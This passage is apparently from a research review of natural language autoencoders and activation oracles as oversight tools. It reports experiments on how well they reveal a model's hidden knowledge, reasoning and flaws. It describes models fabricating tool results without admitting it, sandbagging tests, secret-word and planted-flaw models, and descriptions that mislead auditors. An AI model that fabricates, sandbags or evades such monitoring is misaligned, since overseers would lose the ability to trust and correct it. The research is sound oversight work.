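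This means FVE overstates how much an overseer learns from the description, because the overseer already knows the final token. A stricter baseline than the overall average would be the average activation for that token. Suppose this baseline has an FVE of 0.5 (an invented figure) and the NLA has an FVE of 0.7. The NLA has then recovered (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 40%, of the variance that the token leaves unexplained. This 40% would better indicate how much the description adds to what the overseer already knew.

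The first two parts may matter more than the deletion test suggests. In the post's experiments, replacing them with paragraphs from an unrelated description gave consistently worse results than leaving them out, so the reconstructor must be using them. The third part often hints at the topic too, so the reconstructor may not need the other two.

*nla thought anchors* reports that the first sentence has the largest counterfactual effect on reconstruction, which seems to conflict with this. The two experiments may measure different things. To find the counterfactual effect of a sentence, researchers usually change it and let the model rewrite everything after it. The first sentence's measured effect then includes its influence on the rest of the description, including the part about the final token. Deleting a sentence leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The post also looks at whether descriptions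 contain a model's answer to a question, so its activations may come from positions where the last token matters less.

### Changing the warm start

If Claude's guesses in the warm-start summaries last through training, an overseer may learn more about Claude than about the target model from a description. In 2026, researchers tested this by changing the guesses. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code but used 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With ordinary summaries, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with about 0.75 for Anthropic's.

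The first experiment added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." This opinion was chosen because Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold it. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 steps. A sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. Since descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, the verbalizer did better by using the space for something else.

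The second experiment made the opinion harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, and Claude produced comparisons such as one between an unfinished list and Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it. Neither expressed any affection for Carthage, and one was about Carthage College.

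Given these results, training would probably remove most traces of a bias that Claude brought to every summary, such as a favourite topic or a general attitude. But both experiments used content that had little or no connection to the activation. Training may not remove a false claim that changes with the activation, because such a claim can help the reconstructor.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic. But it correctly quoted the text's last word, "wheat", and it almost always quoted the end of other texts correctly too.

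Before reinforcement learning, a reconstructor trained and tested on the false summaries had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one that used the ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 new texts by having Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and score each one from 0 to 1. They called the claims that matched the text "plausible" because they couldn't know whether a claim was true of the model's computation.

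| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs differ by only 0.02 in FVE, so they look about equally good by that measure, but the first makes about eleven times as many plausible claims. Training made the second NLA's claims slightly more plausible and the first's much less plausible, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate in their Claude NLAs.

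The researchers have two explanations for how descriptions that are almost entirely false can support good reconstructions. The first is that the few true parts are enough, especially the identity of the last token. The Gemma results support this, and so does another run in which they kept only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary. The NLA from that run reached an FVE of 0.67 after just 540 steps.

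The second explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent medieval crafts for texts about textiles and statutes for texts about law, the reconstructor can learn to infer the real topic from the invented one. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on that model's preferences among numbers. Paraphrase tests can't detect this kind of code, because the false claims would keep their meaning when reworded.

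Which explanation is right should matter to an overseer. If reconstruction depends mostly on the identity of the last token, the rest of a description is loosely constrained and often invented. If the false claims follow a pattern, the description contains much more information, but a person who reads it literally will misunderstand it. Giving the second NLA's descriptions to the first NLA's reconstructor could help distinguish these explanations. The last token's identity should help any reconstructor, but a pattern in the false claims should help much less if the reconstructor never learned it.

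A quick follow-up experiment suggests that good reconstruction doesn't require descriptions. One of the researchers trained an NLA whose warm start taught the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. When the reconstructor received the real tokens, it reached an FVE of 0.81, higher than any of these trained NLAs achieved. The verbalizer was bad at recovering the tokens, so the pair reached only 0.19 after the warm start, but this rose to 0.67 after reinforcement learning. By then, the verbalizer was writing imitations of the source. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote a passage about a paleo cookbook that broke off at "macaron", the correct last token. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote solemn advice about friendship and repeated the closing phrase. The researcher had not examined the run closely and was not very confident in the result.

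All these runs used one small, fairly old model, and more documents or a larger model might change the results. The accuracy figures also depend on Opus 4.8's judgement. The 7.6% figure seems low, since both NLAs correctly identified the last token in the published example. Opus may have marked such claims as false because the verbalizer put the right token inside an invented quotation. The comparison between the two NLAs is more reliable than either percentage, because the same judge scored both.

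The Opus 4.6 NLA is much more accurate, with 64% of its thematic claims supported, even though its FVE is only 0.61. The size of the difference is hard to judge because the two groups used different judges and texts, and FVE isn't strictly comparable between models. Still, the comparison suggests that a more capable verbalizer can be more accurate without a higher FVE.

The third experiment is more relevant to claims about the target model's thinking than the two about Carthage. Suppose Claude wrote "the assistant suspects a test" in its summaries whenever a prompt looked artificial. Because the phrase would appear with some activations and not others, it would help the reconstructor recognise artificial prompts, so training would tend to keep it even if the target model never suspected anything. The phrase would also recur at neighbouring tokens, since the prompt looks artificial at all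 of them.

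## Tests in which the right answer is known

Reconstruction experiments can show that a description misreports a text, but not whether it reveals anything about the model. To find out, researchers can choose information that an activation should contain and whose correct value they know. They give the NLA's description to a reader, usually another language model, and ask for the information. If the reader sees nothing else and does better than guessing, the description must contain some of that information.

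Researchers might get the right answer from the text (the topic of a passage, for example), train it into the model (a secret word), or find it by running the model again under different conditions. An overseer who already has the text gains little from a description that repeats part of it. A test therefore shows that a description adds something only if a reader with both the text and the description does better than a reader with the text alone, the transcript-only baseline. Many tests don't include this baseline.

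### Five tests on Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to track the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 through training. One test concerned user traits implied by a conversation, such as gender or occupation. Another used transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking one option per question. The square marked either always the correct option or always a wrong one, and the reader had to work out which from a description.

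Test scores improved during training for all three models, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. The verbalizer also seems to have learned most of what this test measures from the warm-start summaries, since its starting score was already high.

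The Opus 4.6 NLA scored highest on four of the five tests despite its lower FVE, perhaps because its verbalizer is better or because Opus 4.6's activations contain more of the information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all five tests. They use the tests to compare NLAs, especially versions of the same NLA at different points in training, and don't claim that anyone needs an NLA to answer these questions.

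### Comparison with activation oracles

Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, so researchers can test them on the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made oracles by fine-tuning versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training on the question-and-answer data from Pan and colleagues. They compared these with an oracle made directly from Opus 4.6 and with others that had first trained on PastLens, a task in which a model receives an activation and learns to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

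Every oracle made from a verbalizer did better than the one made directly from Opus 4.6. But further reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the verbalizer from just after the warm start sometimes made a better oracle than later versions. PastLens training often worked about as well, and it is simpler and takes less compute. It failed mainly on the test with marked options, where the oracles with the most PastLens training ignored the question and tried to recite the preceding text. Because PastLens only teaches a model to recover text, its good scores add to the earlier concern that oracles may answer by reconstructing the text and reading the answer from it.

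Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10%, so small differences between oracles mean little. For example, in the Safety Sandbagging test (sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability), the researchers tried both "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and a question about whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern. The oracles also made confident false claims. One invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was when the topic was bypassing electronic locks.

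The post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests with a stricter baseline, a language model that received the same tokens as the oracle. The oracle had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.38 when predicting the next token of a model's chain of thought, compared with 0.30 for the baseline. For the previous token, the scores were 0.45 and 0.20. The oracle seems to have got something from the activations that the baseline couldn't get from the tokens. But when a model was about to answer A or B, the oracle predicted the answer little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance).

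The post also reports a test on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was a fine-tuned version of Qwen, so it already contained the facts that the models were hiding, and it answered more readily when it received no activations. A correct answer therefore isn't evidence that the oracle read anything from the activations. An NLA could have the same problem, since its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, with the same knowledge.

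### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

In most of the tests on Claude models, the text gives away the answer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for cases in which the target model does worse from the text than from descriptions of its own activations. They trained NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and chose three kinds of information:

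- the age group of a blog post's author (901 posts, three groups)
- the period in which a prose excerpt was written, between 1700 and 1920 (996 excerpts, three periods)
- the first language of someone writing an essay in English (849 essays, nine languages)

They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen for each piece of information in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with descriptions of activations from four to eight random positions in it. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions.

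A model can learn more from notes about its activations than from the text that produced them, probably because predicting text and answering questions about it are separate skills. A writer's first language affects which words and mistakes come next, so training on prediction favors representing it. But Qwen's training as an assistant probably gave it little practice at naming a writer's first language. The verbalizer's training does reward it for stating such information when that helps the reconstructor.

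The amount of text may also have helped. Qwen received eight descriptions for each position, or 64 for a blog post, so errors in individual descriptions may have partly cancelled out. The warm start could have contributed too, because training on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have taught the verbalizer to connect a style of prose with a period. The information must still have come from the activations, because the verbalizer received nothing else. However, Qwen might have done just as well from the text if it had also trained on Sonnet's summaries. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reading activations and how much from the extra training.

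The result doesn't carry over to stronger models. Bazzani and Mossing found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when given the documents than Qwen was when given the descriptions. If Opus can state an author's first language after reading an essay, the test can't show whether an NLA for Opus reveals knowledge that Opus has but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing expect the tests to work for models about as capable as Qwen3-8B. For other models, researchers would have to find information that the model uses for prediction but can't reliably report, which probably gets harder as models improve.

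The practical lesson for an overseer who wants to know about a document's author is to ask a stronger model to read it, though an overseer of a frontier model may not have one. These tests also involve information that Qwen had little practice in reporting, so they don't show whether descriptions would reveal something a model was trying to hide.

### Hints, fabrications and secret words

Three of Bazzani and Mossing's other tests are closer to auditing. One checks whether a description shows that a hint misled the model. Qwen received 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen answer the last question without the misleading mark. The hint had influenced Qwen if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched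 for difficulty, and gave Opus 4.8 a description of the activation at the last square.

This is harder than the similar test on Claude models, which asks what the squares mean. Here, the reader has to work out what Qwen would have done without the square, which the text doesn't state. But Opus also received 48 other descriptions labelled with the right answer, so it could use any pattern that separated the two groups, even one with no obvious connection to hints. An auditor without labelled examples might not recognise such a pattern.

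Another test checks whether the descriptions show that Qwen made something up. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that Qwen couldn't complete because a tool it needed was broken. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing information and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of activations from the made-up part contained phrases such as "mock license records". "Mock" could refer to the artificial task rather than to Qwen's answer, but only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without a fabrication contained similar signs. If those tasks were equally artificial, the low rate suggests that the phrases do reflect the fabrication. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare types of NLA.

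The secret-word test used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that the activation oracle researchers had released, with 100 prompts per version. Opus read a description of the activation at the start of the assistant's turn and made three guesses at the word. As before, the text can't give away the word, but each version's special training centred on its word, which may make that word unusually prominent in the activations.

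Researchers can also add a known concept to an activation. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to Qwen's layer-12 activations while it processed unrelated documents, then checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concepts. In the main test, the added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer. A concept that arises naturally is probably much weaker, so success in this test shows that an NLA can detect strong signals but is little evidence that it can detect weak ones.

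### Mathematics without written reasoning

When a model answers a maths problem immediately, any intermediate steps happen in its activations. An overseer might most want to see these steps, because there is no chain of thought to read. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a verbalizer could describe them, using 4,913 competition problems. For each problem, they took an activation from just before Qwen's answer and had the verbalizer describe it five times. Opus, which also had the problem and Qwen's answer, checked the descriptions for a plausible account of how Qwen had solved it, such as the use of a particular formula. A description could pass even if Qwen hadn't used that method, and a problem counted as a success if at least one of its five descriptions passed.

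In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) examined this more sceptically. They tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 900 easier competition problems. Gemma and Llama solved fewer than a fifth of them, so the table covers only the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45. The Qwen NLA did much worse than the other two.

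| What the description contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions are least informative when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer would most want an explanation. Across the full set of problems, Gemma gave 763 wrong answers, and only two had a description from which a reader could be reasonably confident of the specific mistake.

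The better descriptions are fairly convincing. When Gemma found the slope of a line through two points, the description contained the formula for a slope, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. Another problem was to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are distinct primes in increasing order. The right answer is 4, the number of ways to choose three of the four prime digits. Gemma answered 10, and the description mentioned the number of ways to choose 3 from 5, which is 10. Most descriptions are much less clear and include several candidate answers and irrelevant numbers.

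Even a clear description may be invented, because the verbalizer could recover the problem and the likely answer from the activation and then write steps that would connect them. Hu and Greenblatt tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten examples and having it invent descriptions from the problem alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than a real one, but the best of ten gave one just as good. This comparison slightly favours the invented descriptions, because picking the best of ten requires the real activation. Still, the reconstruction score gives little reason to think that the real descriptions contain steps that couldn't be guessed from the problem.

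The same problem arises with Gemma's most interesting mistake. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description seems to explain this answer because it mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. But Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the description.

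Some evidence suggests that the verbalizer doesn't invent everything. Its descriptions usually leave out much of the problem's mathematical detail, so it may not have enough information to work out the intermediate numbers itself. But it might recover more of the problem than it writes down.

Hu and Greenblatt also compared the reconstructions with a constant guess, the average activation just before the answer. For Qwen, the constant guess was closer to the real activations. When they varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup someone can buy for a dollar, the average over the variants was closer than the reconstructions from any of the three NLAs. The descriptions could still contain information about the price. Suppose three activations differ in a single number, which is 1, 2 or 3, and the NLA reconstructs it as 11, 12 and 13. Always guessing 2 gives a far smaller error,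 but the NLA's values track the differences perfectly. Gemma's reconstructions responded to the price, Llama's responded weakly, and Qwen's hardly responded at all. Even so, errors this large make it hard to argue that good reconstruction depends on small details of a calculation.

The activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote more fluent solutions, but it was apparently solving the problems itself. When Hu and Greenblatt gave it activations from the text of a problem, it reliably produced neat reasoning that led to the right answer, and did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong.

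The models may also do little hidden reasoning, in which case there would be few steps for even a perfect NLA to describe. They might guess many of the answers, or reach them only after the layer that the NLA reads. Low scores in this test are therefore weaker evidence against NLAs than they appear.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Auditors often want to know why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions help explain this. A good explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were changed, and researchers can check the prediction by making the change.

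The researchers built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to prompts, mostly from real conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function that took two numbers called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

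The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible because they came from explanations that the system had selected for testing. Another model estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

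| Predicting model | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and with more descriptions or better prompts.

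The descriptions did affect the predictions. Gemma once recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that a chatbot must reply in natural language. No description mentioned that MiniLM lacks this ability, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would matter. In another case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

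Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. An auditor could make the same mistake by treating a cause as less likely because the descriptions don't mention it.

The descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, only three had a description that explicitly stated the causal link. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. If half of all edits change the behaviour, an edit with a clue has about a 61% chance of doing so, and an edit without one has about a 43% chance. Most of this evidence was already in the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-only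 predictions raised the AUC by just 0.001.

Activation tools have done better in tests on models with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training leaves something in the activations that stands out from the prompt, such as a secret word. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually part of the prompt, so it isn't surprising when a description mentions it. If they are right, success on planted flaws may overstate how well an NLA would explain flaws that arose naturally.

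The test has limits. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so these questions don't require an NLA. The researchers also barred the predictors from steering, because that would come close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. In a summary of the work on Anthropic's alignment blog, the researchers suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. Audits often make claims about what a model believed, and these can be useful even if the belief didn't cause the behaviour. But such claims often imply a cause. An auditor who is reassured that a model thought it had permission presumably expects that it would otherwise have acted differently. The researchers recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence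 only.

### Guessing the cause from the behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, and a tool could be useful for this without improving predictions. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases from the NLA paper, including the rhyming couplet and a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the explanation the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

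This weakens the case that the NLA was needed to think of these explanations, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The people who wrote the descriptions of the behaviour already knew its cause, and may have included details that hinted at it. Earlier research on the couplet might also have been in the models' training data. An auditor with five hypotheses still has to decide which to test first. The NLA might help with that, although the experiments with prompt edits give little reason to expect it.

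An NLA has a clearer advantage when nobody has noticed a behaviour to explain. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions is a separate use, which their test doesn't measure.

### Three reasons why information may be missing

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test scores over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging 12 training runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores for mathematics and historical period fell. The scores for author age and the influence of hints stayed roughly flat, while those for secret words and added concepts rose for most of training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description may lack useful information, and each fits some of these patterns.

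**The activation may not contain the information**, which could explain the flat scores. Opus 4.8 found age much harder to infer from the text than period or first language, so Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. The influence of a hint depends on what Qwen would have done without it, and a model has no obvious need to represent this while answering. This explanation fits an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, although only it had access to its own activations. But an earlier study of the same two models did find an advantage in predicting their own behaviour when the edits only removed hints, so the question is open.

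**The activation may contain the information, but training may not reward the verbalizer for including it.** This would explain why scores for mathematics and historical period fell as reconstruction improved. Like the details discussed earlier, a solution method may matter to a reader but barely affect the reconstruction, so the verbalizer may omit it to make room for other details. The verbalizer probably had less room than usual in these experiments, because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, less than a third of the limit in the original NLA paper.

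Training may reward the verbalizer for including information that it has not yet learned to report. Secret words and added concepts fit this pattern, and longer training or a better training method might recover more of them.

These explanations are tentative, since a flat score could also mean that the judge can't make better use of the descriptions. Probes could help distinguish between them. If a probe on the same activations can identify an author's age group much better than a reader of the descriptions can, the activations contain the information and the NLA is leaving it out. If the probe also fails, a different layer or position may be worth trying before more training. The falling scores are a reason for developers to decide when to stop training by testing for the information auditors need, and not by FVE alone.

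## Changing the training recipe to lose less

Stopping training at the right point can save some useful information, but the verbalizer still receives only one activation from one layer, and its reward still doesn't depend on whether its claims are true. Bazzani and Mossing changed these parts of the standard recipe in turn. Their baseline is an ordinary NLA for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. They trained the baseline and each main variant three times with different random seeds, because scores can differ between runs with identical settings.

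### Reading several layers

The baseline NLA was trained only on activations from layer 24, but it sometimes does better with those from other layers. For six of the twenty models with a secret word (those with snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), it named the word more reliably from an early-layer activation. It also described concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. This information has probably faded by layer 24, or other content there obscures it. If so, further training on layer 24 might recover little of it.

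Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The new NLA named the six words more often, detected more injected concepts, and did about as well as the baseline or better on the other tests. Bazzani and Mossing don't find the gain on injected concepts surprising, since the verbalizer now receives the layer 12 activation directly. The six words are also a favourable sample, because they are the ones for which early layers had already worked better.

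The reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24. If layer 10 contains a secret word that is no longer present in layer 24, mentioning the word helps a human reader but not the reconstruction, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. Bazzani and Mossing tried to fix this by reconstructing layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. They tested two designs for the reconstructor, and neither was clearly better than reconstructing layer 24 alone.

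Activation oracles also benefit from extra layers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle given activations from five neighbouring layers did better than one given activations from a single layer, especially on tasks that compare two models. But most of the gain came from choosing a good layer, about 65% of the way through the model.

### Reading earlier positions

Bazzani and Mossing next gave the verbalizer a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. If h is the current layer-24 activation and h_s is the one at an earlier token s, the summary is

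z = Σ w_s · W_V h_s, where w_s is proportional to exp(τ · cos(h, W_K h_s))

The weights w_s add up to 1. Training adjusts the matrices W_K and W_V, which determine how much weight each earlier token gets and what the summary takes from it. It also adjusts τ, and a larger τ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. The verbalizer receives z alongside the 28 activations from the current token.

This method, called attention pooling, improved scores for the period when a text was written and made little difference to other scores. A summary of earlier tokens could well help with period because the clues, such as old-fashioned words, are spread over many tokens. That doesn't explain why scores for an author's age or first language didn't improve, since those clues are spread out too.

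A simpler approach is to give the verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens and have the reconstructor rebuild the last one. Bazzani and Mossing trained two such NLAs. These also did better on historical period, but their descriptions copied much more of the text, repeating an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A token is usually easy to recover from its own activation, so 12 activations in a row probably let the verbalizer spell out the whole phrase.

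To find out how much copying could contribute to the score, the researchers trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so copying those tokens could supply up to four fifths of the NLA's score. If these tokens are the baseline, as the final token was in the earlier example, the NLA explains (0.8 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 44%, of the remaining variance. This test doesn't measure how much the NLA actually relies on copying. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider copying a major problem at present, because the NLA's other test scores held up.

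### Averaging over long transcripts

Describing every token of a long transcript costs too much, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried describing averages. They scale each activation to length 1 and average the activations over a window of w tokens:

h̄ = (1/w) · Σ h_s / ‖h_s‖

Averaging activations over windows of 16 tokens reduces the number of descriptions needed for a 10,000-token transcript from 10,000 to 625, but it can dilute a signal. Suppose each activation contains unrelated content of length 1, pointing in a different random direction at each token. Averaging w activations partly cancels this content, reducing its length to about 1/√w. Suppose also that a secret word adds a signal of length 0.3 at a single token, while a fabrication adds an equally strong signal at each of 16 consecutive tokens.

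| Window | Unrelated content | Secret word | Secret word ÷ unrelated | Fabrication | Fabrication ÷ unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.08 | 0.300 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.60 |

As the window grows, the secret word gets harder to detect, while the fabrication gets easier to detect until the window is longer than the made-up passage. Bazzani and Mossing found both patterns in their tests. Descriptions named the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, and recovery fell steadily with wider windows. Wider windows helped with the fabrication because signs of it were about equally common throughout the made-up passage. The effects in real models are probably less regular than in the table, since neighbouring activations share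 a lot and their unrelated content won't cancel as neatly.

An ordinary NLA isn't trained on averaged activations, so Bazzani and Mossing trained a multiscale NLA, which received single-token inputs 75% of the time and averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens otherwise. On averages over wide windows, it recovered secret words and injected concepts better than the multilayer NLA did. It also recovered more secret words from single tokens, and the researchers don't know why. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained an NLA on the kind of input it would be used on. They continued its reinforcement learning on differences between two models' activations, and it then recovered more secret words from models it hadn't been trained on.

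Another way to save compute is to describe only some of the tokens. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) produced 4.7 million descriptions, covering every token in four sets of transcripts. A model judged whether each description was relevant to the threat an auditor would be looking for, such as an instruction planted by an attacker. On three of the sets, between 1% and 30% of descriptions were relevant. The researchers then tried to predict which tokens would have useful descriptions. A ranking based on the structure of the chat, such as whether a token was in a user's message or the assistant's reply, usually beat rankings based on the model's computation. On three of the four sets, describing 5% of tokens kept 95.8% of the success rate achieved by describing every token.

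That ranking was learned from labelled transcripts, and within each set the threat was always in the same part of the conversation. It may work less well for an auditor who doesn't know what the threat is or where to expect it. The results also suggest that secret words aren't always as localised as in the table. In twelve models hiding the words "moon", "ship" or "snow", descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, so a wide window would often include several of them.

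### Rewarding true claims

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing took the three NLAs with attention pooling and trained each for another 50 steps with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations of it, and a group of descriptions. It scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy, checking claims about the text against the source and claims about what comes next against the continuations. A score of s added

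0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward, so a 9 added 0.0213 and a 1 subtracted the same amount.

This substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were true. The NLAs became less sensitive to injected concepts, but their other scores didn't fall meaningfully. The reward may have directly caused the loss of sensitivity. An injected concept isn't in the text, so a verbalizer that learns to mention only what fits the text will tend to leave it out, even though an overseer would want to know about it. But the NLAs still recovered secret words about as well as before, and those aren't in the text either, so 50 steps may have done limited harm.

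The reward can't make claims about the model's thinking more accurate. The judge can't check these claims, so under its instructions they neither raise nor lower the score. But the judge is also instructed to reserve the lowest score, 1, for descriptions that are mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable, so a description mainly about the model's thinking could get a 1 even if it were right.

When Bazzani and Mossing applied this kind of supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One source text was about an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The baseline's description wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised NLA's description referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". The short final phase avoided most of this vagueness, raising the judged vagueness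 score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

The vagueness may reflect what the activation contains. If it holds the idea of a university but not which one, the verbalizer can satisfy the judge only by leaving out the name. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports some evidence for this from Qwen2.5-7B. After correcting for chance, probes on single activations recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that made the reconstruction worse when altered. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed which ones counted toward the reward.

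A fact check that needs less compute seems to have worked better. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes training an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B with a reward for each name, number or other specific that appears word for word in the source. Over 800 further steps, the share of specifics found in the source rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE barely changed (0.413 to 0.419). So false details aren't necessary for this level of reconstruction, even though the reconstructor had been using them. Before the change, swapping the specifics for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the more abstract content lowered it by only 0.072.

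The rise to 42% is hard to interpret because the share also goes up if the verbalizer names fewer things, and an exact-match reward encourages copying. The result comes from one model, and its FVE is well below the 0.6–0.8 of Anthropic's NLAs.

Rewards for accuracy can also damage the writing. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trains a model to recover the source text rather than to reconstruct the activation, so its method isn't an NLA. Its preference training favours outputs that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers. After four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, the score for questions about the gist had risen from 0.415 to 0.593, but the share of outputs in which at least half the four-word sequences were repeats had risen from 0.6% to 28%.

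### Changing the reconstruction task

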